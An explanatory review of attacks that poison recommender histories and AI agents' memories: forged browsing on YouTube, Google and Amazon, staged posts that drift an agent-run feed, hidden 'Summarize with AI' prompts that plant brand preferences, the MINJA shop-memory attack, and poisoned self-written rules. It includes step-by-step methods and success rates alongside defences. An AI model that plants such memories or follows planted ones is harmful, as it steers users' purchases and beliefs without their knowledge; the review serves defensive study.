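Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, polluted histories on YouTube, Google and Amazon. At the time, a browser logged in to a service identified its user in every request to that service, even when an unrelated website triggered the request. A web page could therefore make a visitor's browser secretly open a product page or run a search, and the service would record the action as the visitor's. This technique, called cross-site request forgery, did not require the visitor's password or a fault in the browser.

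The attacker also had to work out which actions would promote the target. YouTube recommended videos that people with similar histories had enjoyed, so the researchers added views of videos that led YouTube to suggest the target. On Amazon, they added a view of a related product or a search for words from the target's name. On Google, they added searches related to the target page.

| Service | What the researchers promoted | Accounts | Success rate |
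|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Videos from each of 100 popular channels | New | 100% |
| YouTube | Videos from one less popular channel | 22 volunteers' | 64% |
| Google, next few searches | Pages already in the top ten | New | 44% |
| Google, next few searches | Pages ranked 11th to 30th | New | 28% |
| Google, lasting effect | Pages already in the top ten | New | 17% |
| Google, lasting effect | Pages ranked 11th to 30th | New | Under 1% |
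| Amazon | Best-sellers in 32 categories | New | About 78% |
| Amazon | Best-selling gift cards only | New | 5% |

On Google, the attack counted as a success if a page already in the top ten rose at least one place or a lower page reached the top ten. By Xing, Meng and colleagues' own counts, it worked in the short term for 729 of 2,136 pages, or about a third, although they write that it raised most websites. This short-term boost ended after four searches or ten minutes. For the lasting effect, they tried 25 sets of searches per page and counted the page if any set worked, so 17% is not the chance that a given set would succeed. But a seller could do the same trial and error on its own accounts, and the effect of a successful set tended to last, with 72 of 100 promoted pages still promoted after 60 unrelated searches.

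Amazon's figure measures how often the target appeared on the home page, not how often it sold. Amazon based those recommendations on the latest search and the most recently viewed products, and stored both in the browser instead of the customer's account. A little ordinary browsing would have replaced the false entries. Obscure products were also harder to promote, because few shoppers had viewed or bought them together with anything else.

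Long watch histories gave YouTube users some protection, but not reliably. One volunteer had watched almost 3,500 videos, and the promoted channel still appeared beside nearly 80% of the videos played on that account.

### Later tests and fixes

An attacker with nothing to sell can still make money by polluting a user's profile. Meng, Xing and colleagues (2014), in *Your Online Interests*, made a website's visitors look like people whom advertisers pay more to reach. When they replayed the browsing of 619 real people, the attack changed up to 74% of the ads that follow shoppers from a site they have visited, and up to 12% of the ads based on general interests. The website's advertising income rose by up to a third on average.

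The main general fix came from browsers. Services recognise a logged-in user by a cookie, a small file that the browser sends with each request. Since July 2020, according to SameSite Wiki, Google's Chrome has by default withheld cookies from hidden requests that other websites trigger, unless the service opts out. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, called the protection "reasonably robust" against some forged requests. But web.dev's *SameSite cookies explained* lists Safari as not supporting this default, and Chrome still sends most cookies when somebody follows a link to the service. Xing, Meng and colleagues don't report a response from any of the three companies, so it is unclear when each of them fixed the flaw.

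Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, set up a router that altered unencrypted web pages passing through it so that a user's browser would visit chosen items in the background. On nine YouTube accounts created for the test, the promoted videos appeared among the home-page recommendations. On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, none of 50 promoted products appeared in the "You may like" list in 100 checks. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Taobao used the list for products that it wanted to promote.

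Encrypting web pages prevents this tampering, and a service can also check whether many accounts at one internet address all visit the same item. Neither measure stops malware on the user's device, which *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (2022) lists as one way to pollute a profile.

### When the user is an AI agent

Browser protections check where a request came from. They don't help if the attacker can get the user's own agent to act, because the agent has permission to use the account. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) studied an agent that runs a person's social media account. The attacker writes posts that suit the person's profile, the agent likes some of them, and the platform then shows more posts of the same kind.

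Loops like this also form without an attacker. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) cites studies in which watching conspiracy or radical videos led YouTube to keep recommending them, sometimes more than before. An attacker adds to the loop by preparing the posts it will pick up next.

The experiments used a simplified version of OASIS, a social media simulator. It converts each post, and the user's profile, into a list of numbers and measures how similar any two lists are. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. Each post's score is

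score = match × (1 + resemblance),

where the match is the post's similarity to the user's profile and the resemblance is its average similarity to the posts the agent recently liked. Before the agent has liked anything, the score is simply the match.

Suppose a planted post has a profile match of 0.70 and a clean post has a match of 0.80, so the clean post ranks higher. The agent then likes several earlier planted posts. The new planted post has a similarity of 0.95 to those liked posts, and the clean post has a similarity of 0.60. The planted post now scores 0.70 × (1 + 0.95) = 1.365, and the clean post scores 0.80 × (1 + 0.60) = 1.28. The planted post now ranks higher, although neither the posts nor the profile has changed.

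### Moving the feed by stages

The attacker can't go straight to a post with a match of, say, 0.60. Even with a perfect resemblance, that post would score only 1.20, less than the clean post. The attacker needs a chain of posts, each a little further from the profile than the last.

Xing, He and Li assume that clean posts differ from the profile in random directions. A clean post's resemblance to the recent likes is then roughly its match multiplied by theirs. If the clean post has a match of 0.80 and the recent likes have a match of 0.75, the resemblance is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, as in the example. Planted posts can resemble the recent likes more closely because the attacker writes them to resemble one another. The table shows the same calculation for a longer chain, with the clean post's match fixed at 0.80.

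| Match of the recent likes | Clean post's score | Match of the next planted post | Resemblance it needs to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likes yet | 0.80 | 0.82 | None |
| 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 0.66 | 1.22 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 0.63 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The required resemblance approaches 1, so the steps have to get smaller and the drift eventually stops. At the limit, the recent likes are nearly identical to the planted post, which has a match of m and scores 2m. A clean post with a match of c scores c(1 + cm). The planted post keeps its place only if 2m is at least as large, which gives

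m ≥ c / (2 − c²).

In the full model, c is the match of the clean post that barely qualifies for the feed. The limit is about 0.59 when c is 0.80 and about 0.76 when c is 0.90. A feed can therefore drift further when the platform has fewer clean posts that suit the user.

### The experiment

Xing, He and Li simulated 50 users, one at a time, with 2,000 clean posts and 200 planted ones. The attacker added all the planted posts at the start, in five stages of 40 posts each. In each of 400 rounds, the platform picked the 100 highest-scoring posts and showed the agent ten of them at random. The five most recent likes counted towards the scores. The last-stage posts had a target match 0.12 below that of the hundredth-best clean post, so the platform would not have picked them on match alone.

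The table gives averages per user for the six models that played the agent.

| Model | First round with five last-stage posts among the ten shown | Low-match planted posts that reached the top 100 | Number of those the agent liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 178.5 | 57.3 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 187.7 | 47.7 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 208.6 | 48.9 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222.4 | 68.3 | 57.0 |
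| GPT-5.4 | 233.8 | 52.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 247.2 | 54.6 | 36.6 |

The planted posts could shift a model's feed even when the model liked them no more often than clean posts. The attacker had given them sharper openings or hints of popularity and expertise, and most models did like them more often. But DeepSeek V4 Pro liked both kinds about 12% of the time, and its feed still drifted sooner than most.

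The first column shows when last-stage posts first filled half the feed, not whether they kept that share. With GPT-5.4-nano, only 20 of the 40 last-stage posts, on average, ever reached the top 100. Even if all 20 were there at once, they would fill an average of two of the feed's ten places, and five or more would appear in about one round in 40. Posts from all five stages together could fill much more of the feed.

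Some of the drift may also come from a shrinking supply of clean posts. The simulator removed each post once the agent liked it, and GPT-5.4-nano liked roughly one post a round, so by round 200 it would have used up about 200 of the better-matched posts. A real feed would keep getting new ones.

The tests of history length suggest that the likes matter as well. Later-stage posts appeared sooner when the platform counted the last one or five likes than when it counted none. Counting ten or 20 slowed them a little, because likes from earlier stages kept raising the scores of posts still left in those stages. Later-stage posts also appeared sooner when likes had more weight in the score. The chain was less essential than the theory implies. With only the last stage present, 40 of the 50 users still saw its posts, because the agent also liked clean posts that happened to resemble them.

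Xing, He and Li repeated the test with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent could like a post, refresh the feed or do nothing. They report that planted posts again made up a large share of the feed, but they show this only in a graph.

### What had changed

In the main runs, the agent had no memory, its weights didn't change, and OpenClaw started a new session every round. The drift was stored in the platform's list of recent likes. Deleting that list would return every score to the plain match, and five new likes for clean posts would replace the whole list. The loop persists only because the changed feed keeps showing the agent similar posts to like.

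In another test with GPT-5.4-nano, the agent could see its own recent likes. Telling it to prefer similar posts sped up the drift, while telling it to prefer variety slowed the drift considerably and let in fewer planted posts. An agent with stored preferences could therefore strengthen or weaken the loop.

### From a social feed to a shop

Shopping recommenders also compare products by similarity, give weight to recent activity and treat that activity as a sign of taste. In *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, Sun (2026) argues that agents are more likely to act for people in shops than on social media, because people want to enjoy entertainment themselves but mostly care about the outcome of a purchase. In Sun's model of a shop where agents act for people, the platform learns from the user's and the agent's actions together. An agent that opens 20 pages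 for steel kettles to compare prices could therefore fill its user's history with steel kettles.

But several things would make the attack harder in a shop. The attacker in *The Like Trap* knew the user's profile, which a seller usually can't see. Listing 40 believable products is harder than writing 40 posts, and fake purchases cost money, unlike fake likes. Shopping agents also tend to have explicit instructions, such as a maximum price or a minimum battery life, that rule out many unsuitable products whatever their rank. The simulated feed also ignored popularity and other users, which both influence a shop's ranking. The most exposed shops would be those that give much weight to clicks and saved items, the nearest equivalent of likes.

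If a shop retrains on these records, the effect could also spread from one customer to others. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates a recommender of this kind, which retrains on all users' latest choices before each new round. *The Like Trap* keeps its scoring rule fixed, so its results don't show whether the effect spreads to other users.

### Breaking the loop

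Xing, He and Li didn't test any defences for the platform, but their scoring rule shows where some could work. A diversity rule could limit how many of the ten places go to items that closely resemble one another. This would greatly hinder planted posts, which must closely resemble earlier ones to outscore clean posts. The platform could also reserve some places for items chosen by their match alone, so that the agent always has clean items to like. A shopper who wants to see ten similar kettles would see fewer of them, though.

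Resetting the history would rank the planted post in the example below the clean one again, but any remaining first-stage posts still suit the profile and can restart the chain. A full reset also deletes the honest entries that dilute false ones. Zhang and colleagues found that pollution worked better on the five YouTube accounts whose histories they had cleared than on the four they had left alone. Deleting only the suspicious entries is safer, if the user or the platform can find them.

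The platform could instead give less weight to automated actions. If an agent's likes had a fifth of their usual weight, the planted post would score 0.70 × 1.19 = 0.83 and the clean post 0.80 × 1.12 = 0.90, so the clean post would stay ahead. The match a planted post needs to outrank the clean one would rise from 0.59 to about 0.75.

Some evidence suggests that agents' activity is a poor guide to taste anyway. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tried to predict which forums agents would join next on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Recommending the most popular forums worked better than a standard method that learns each agent's tastes, and the agents' descriptions of themselves didn't help. Those agents weren't shopping for anyone, though. If a customer leaves all the shopping to an agent that follows instructions well, the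 agent's choices may be the platform's best evidence of the customer's taste, and discounting them would make the recommendations less personal.

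## Brand preferences planted in an assistant's memory

Besides faking likes to mislead a system about what a person wants, a seller can plant a preference directly, as a note in the memory of the person's assistant. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were already trying this. Its security researchers had found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that told AI assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI".

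### How text on a web page becomes a memory

Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt. When someone follows such a link, the assistant opens with the prompt already filled in and may act on it at once. A legitimate summary button contains a prompt to summarize the page. The buttons that Microsoft found also included an instruction to remember the company. The user gets the summary and may not notice that the assistant has also saved a note. In later conversations, that note looks just like one the user requested.

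Developers can design an assistant to treat instructions in the pages it reads as untrusted, but a prompt carried by a link arrives as the user's own message. So does text that someone tricks the user into pasting, which Microsoft lists as another way to plant a memory. A third way is to hide instructions in an email, document or web page, and separating the user's words from outside content is a more useful defense there.

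### What Microsoft counted

The researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. The companies behind the prompts were all real businesses, in industries including finance, health, law and recipes, and one sold security products. Free software makes the buttons easy to add, and its promoters promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory". None of the published examples promotes a product in a shop. Most are instructions to treat a website as an authority on some subject, while the most aggressive kind inserts a full sales pitch, with product features.

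These counts of attempts don't measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note, or how often a saved note changed a later recommendation. They may also miss many attempts, because a button that appears only on a website leaves no trace in email.

The evidence that the method can work is Microsoft's demonstration with an invented website. The Decoder describes a screenshot of a memory, dated 29 January 2026, that lists the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. Microsoft doesn't report asking the assistant for advice afterwards. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large cloud contract because of a manipulated recommendation, are hypothetical.

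Microsoft says the attacks' success varied between assistants and changed over time as protections improved. Its own protections include filters for known attack patterns, separation of users' instructions from outside content, continuous monitoring, and controls that let users see and delete memories. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft gives no success rates before or after these changes and doesn't describe what other providers changed.

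### Laboratory tests of planted memories

Researchers have measured the later steps in experiments, though not with summary buttons. In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) planted opinions in OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, through social media comments. Their attacker also publishes a skill, an add-on that tells an agent how to do a task, here summarising a social feed. Only the comments contain an opinion, and only the skill tells the agent to save them, so a filter that examines either one alone has little to flag. The skill passed all eight scanners the researchers tried.

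Agents running on six smaller models later gave answers that matched the planted opinion at least 96% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 91% of the time in two of the four kinds of task, and the opinion had some influence in the other two. These rates apply to users who have installed the attacker's skill, which requires more from the victim than clicking a button.

*Is it my preference?* (2026) comes closer to shopping. It examines agents that read other people's preferences in an online community, store them as their own user's, and then choose a service to match. As a baseline, the study removed those memories and gave an agent 22 shopping requests and ten services to choose from. The agent used nine of the ten and chose its favourite for seven requests, or 32%. The attack succeeded far more often than that. The baseline is needed because an agent with a planted preference for that favourite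 would appear to follow it about a third of the time even if the memory had no effect.

### A shopping record that redirects other people's requests

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a planted memory in a simulated shop. Their agent saves each request and the steps it took if the user is satisfied with the outcome. For each new request, it retrieves the three most similar records and uses them as examples. All users share one memory, so one shopper's records can influence what the agent does for another.

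Suppose an attacker wants requests for product A to lead to product B. The attack, called MINJA, works in stages:

1. The attacker asks for A and adds a few sentences of explanation, for instance that A is no longer available and the agent should look for B.
2. The agent reasons its way from A to B. The attacker accepts the result, and the agent saves it.
3. The attacker repeats the request with a little less explanation each time. The agent fills in the missing reasoning from the records it has already saved.
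4. Eventually the memory contains a plain request for A, followed by reasoning that leads to B.

When a real shopper asks for A, the agent retrieves these records as examples of how to handle the request. The attacker's approval in the second step is false feedback because it marks a bad outcome as good.

The shop, WebShop, contains 1.18 million products from Amazon. For each of nine product pairs, Dong and colleagues mixed 15 attack requests with 50 ordinary ones, then sent 30 new requests for A. The agent followed the planted reasoning to B 77.4% of the time with GPT-4 and 98.9% of the time with GPT-4o. With GPT-4, the rate ranged from 57% to 97% across pairs. These rates count reasoning that led to B, whether or not the agent then bought it. Performance on requests for other products fell by less than two percentage points, so a general test of the agent would probably not have revealed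 the attack.

Adding more ordinary requests did not protect the agent. When Dong and colleagues raised the number from 25 to 100 for three of the product pairs, the attack's success rate with GPT-4o stayed between 97% and 99%. The agent consults only the three records most similar to the new request, so adding unrelated records doesn't dilute the false ones the way honest clicks or ratings dilute fake ones. However, none of the ordinary requests concerned product A. In a real shop, honest records of a popular product would compete with the false ones for those three places, so an obscure product would be an easier target.

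The shared memory is a bigger limitation. If an assistant keeps a separate memory for each customer, the attacker can poison only the memory for their own account, unless they take over someone else's.

### Lessons that agents write for themselves

Some agents review their records of recent tasks, write general rules based on them, and retrieve those rules in later tasks. An agent that bought a cheap kettle that arrived cracked might write a rule to always buy the most expensive kettle. That rule would waste money on later orders, even though the record it came from is accurate.

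In *OEP* (May 2026), Wang, Lou and colleagues attacked the step in which an agent turns records into rules. Their attacker is an ordinary user who submits ten worked cases, each with a problem, a solution and a disaster. In two travel cases, the agent books a flight just before a hurricane and a mountain cabin just before a blizzard. From these cases, the agent wrote a rule to check the weather before any travel booking, and it later did so for a user with an indoor business meeting. That rule only adds a step. In the medical tests, the agent learned to favour the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences, and so gave wrong answers.

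The tests used 350 maths questions, 350 medical questions and 114 requests that required tools. None involved shopping. The table compares agents that learned only from ordinary experience with agents that also learned from the attacker's cases.

| Agent | Test | Ordinary experience | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with LangChain memory | Maths, correct answers | 92.9% | 38.6% |
| | Medicine, correct answers | 85.7% | 44.9% |
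| | Tool use, steps per request | 1.16 | 2.83 |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenClaw | Maths, correct answers | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| | Medicine, correct answers | 93.1% | 69.4% |
| | Tool use, steps per request | 1.31 | 3.08 |

The rules lasted, too. In the tool tests, the attack still succeeded 72% of the time after 50 further ordinary requests.

The results from Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that alarming stories produce bad rules much more readily than correct experience does. With GPT-4o, cases misled the agent 52% to 72% of the time when they included the disaster, but only 10% to 18% when they gave just the problem and solution. The paper makes a broader claim, that the cases are correct where they arose and harmful only once the agent generalises from them. But some of the published cases aren't correct even in their own setting. In one, the solution is a misdiagnosis that the description of the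 disaster corrects.

Writing rules made agents go wrong more often than only rereading the original cases, which led to errors 34% to 65% of the time. The attack had little effect when most cases in the batch an agent reviewed were ordinary, so a shopping agent that learns mainly from its own user's orders would be hard to mislead.

### How a wrong preference spreads through a shopping task

A false memory matters more if later steps don't correct it. In *Shopping Companion*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied how preference errors affect shopping agents when there is no manipulation. Their benchmark, published in March 2026, has 1,000 tasks and about 1.3 million products from the marketplace Lazada. It hides a customer's preferences in long chat histories on other subjects. The agent has to find them, search for products, check the details and recommend something. Half the tasks call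 for one product, and the others call for a bundle that fits a budget and a voucher's terms. GPT-5 succeeded in 75% of the single-product tasks and 54% of the bundle tasks.

GPT-5 usually consulted its memory in the first two or three turns and spent the rest of the task on products. If it had the wrong preference by then, that preference misdirected every later search. For example, if its memory contained a planted note about a kettle brand, the agent might put the brand in its search terms, get back only that brand's kettles, and check each one against the same false note. It could therefore buy the wrong kettle even if it carried out every later step properly.

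Yu and colleagues traced 27 of 69 failed tasks to product details the agent never checked, and 14 to unsupported preferences or skipped steps. Better checking would help with the largest group of failures but wouldn't expose a planted preference, because the agent would be checking products against that preference.

Errors also become more likely as the number of preferences grows. The single-product tasks involved about two on average, and the bundles between five and six. If an agent gets each preference right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets two right 90% of the time and all six right only 74% of the time.

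### The missing long-run experiment

No published experiment appears to have exposed a shopping agent to sponsored results or false ratings over many sessions, then removed them and tested whether its choices had changed. The single-session studies stop after one choice, and Xing, He and Li didn't retest their simulated feed without the planted posts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, also found little evidence on how agents behave when they resume learning after a repair.

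*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) has a suitable method for the retest, although it studies genuine preferences about how an agent should interact with its user. Each test starts a new session in which the agent has its memory but none of the earlier conversations. The researchers discard any changes a test makes, so it can't affect the next one. They repeat each test three times and compare the results with those of an agent that has no memory.

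In a shopping version, researchers could give two groups of agents the same series of errands. One group would see pages on which a particular brand was always sponsored and highly rated, and the other would see shuffled pages. Both would then choose from shuffled pages of eight equally good products. If memory had no effect, each group would choose the brand about 12.5% of the time. To detect a rise to 20%, the researchers would need about 380 independent choices from each group. Choices by agents with the same history aren't independent, so the researchers would also need many separate histories. Wiping the memories and testing again would show whether the notes had caused the difference.

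### Filtering memories and recording their sources

Several studies have tested filters, with mixed results. The first column of figures gives either the share of planted material the filter caught or the attack's success rate before and after the defence.

| Defence | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on new memories, tested by Seo and colleagues | Caught 82.1% | Flagged 5.6% of honest entries |
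| GPT-4o checking shopping requests for any risk, tested by Dong and colleagues | Caught 53 of 135 | Flagged none of 50 ordinary requests |
| Model that audits cases and memories, tested on OEP's maths attack | 59% to 40% | Not given |
| Search for wider examples before writing a rule, same attack | 59% to 37% | Not given |
| Debate between several agents before writing a rule, same attack | 59% to 29% | Not given |

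As with filters for fake accounts, a 5.6% error rate is a problem if planted memories are rare. If one entry in 100 is planted, a user would lose nearly seven real preferences for each false one removed. The last two defences also require extra searches or agents for every lesson.

Filters can also miss content planted through an agent's updates to itself. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent that learns from its own work. They report that the planted content persisted in all 40 cases, though they also say the agent's security scanner blocked one. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that agents which save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. Saving less would therefore help, but the assistant would forget more of what its user tells it.

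If an assistant recorded where each memory came from, it could keep every memory but treat them differently. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from permission to let it influence a decision. For instance, an assistant could remember that its user read an article on a kettle maker's website but ignore that memory when it ranks kettles.

None of these studies measures how well such labels work, but the attacks show where simple ones would fail. A prompt from a summary button looks like the user's own words, so the assistant would have to record that it came from a link. In OEP, the agent writes the harmful rule itself, so a label that named only the author would make the rule look trustworthy. The rule would also need to carry the labels of the cases it was based on.

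### Asking the user first

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash (2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. Columbia Journalism Review contrasts this finding with OpenAI's memory documentation, which tells users five times that they are in control.

An assistant could ask the user before it saves a preference, but questions take effort to answer. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose assistants could ask about preferences the assistants didn't yet know. Users were worse off when the assistant asked about every unknown preference than when it asked about none. In the paper's example, a question takes the user 0.15 units of effort and the answer improves each later task by 0.05, so the question is worth asking only if the assistant uses the answer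 more than three times.

The same figures can show when an assistant should ask its user to confirm a memory. Suppose a false preference does 0.05 units of harm in each of 20 later tasks, or 1 unit in total. If one new memory in 100 is false, confirming a memory prevents 0.01 units of harm on average, far less than the 0.15 units caused by asking. If the memory names a brand, came from a link on that brand's website, and has a 50% chance of being unwanted, confirming it prevents 0.5 units on average. An assistant that asked only about memories like this would rarely bother its user.

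Corrections also have limits. In the *Shopping Companion* tests, GPT-5's average success rate rose from 64.5% to 68.5% when a simulated user said whether the agent had made any mistakes about preferences, and to 70% when the user said which preferences were wrong or missing. Giving the agent the relevant conversations raised the rate to 79%, more than twice the improvement from the more detailed feedback.

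### Expiry, inspection and deletion

Making memories expire would limit how long a planted preference lasts, but a company can plant it again each time the user clicks one of its buttons. Dong and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker can run MINJA just before the victim goes shopping.

Even genuine memories can mislead an assistant when they are out of date. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a simulated user whose food preferences changed over 20 tasks. One type of memory, which searched past records for words in the new request, sometimes returned outdated preferences that misled the agent. It scored 0.18 lower than a memory that used summaries maintained by a language model. Most of the gap came from the search failing to find preferences that were in the memory, so deleting old records would have solved only part of the problem. A fixed expiry date could also erase an allergy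 along with an outdated brand preference. Setting shorter limits for brands than for allergies would reduce that risk.

Microsoft advises people to delete any assistant memories they don't recognise. Copilot users can remove individual entries or turn the feature off. The people in Dash's study had about 26 memories each, few enough to read in a few minutes, but a false one is harder to recognise when the assistant wrote nearly all of them. Dash found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said or done. A planted preference for a well-known kettle brand would look ordinary among the other 16%, which weren't necessarily false.

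Deleting the note may not undo its effects. Any orders it led to stay in the customer's purchase history, and any rule the assistant wrote from those orders stays in its memory. To remove the preference completely, the assistant would have to track which orders and rules each memory had influenced.
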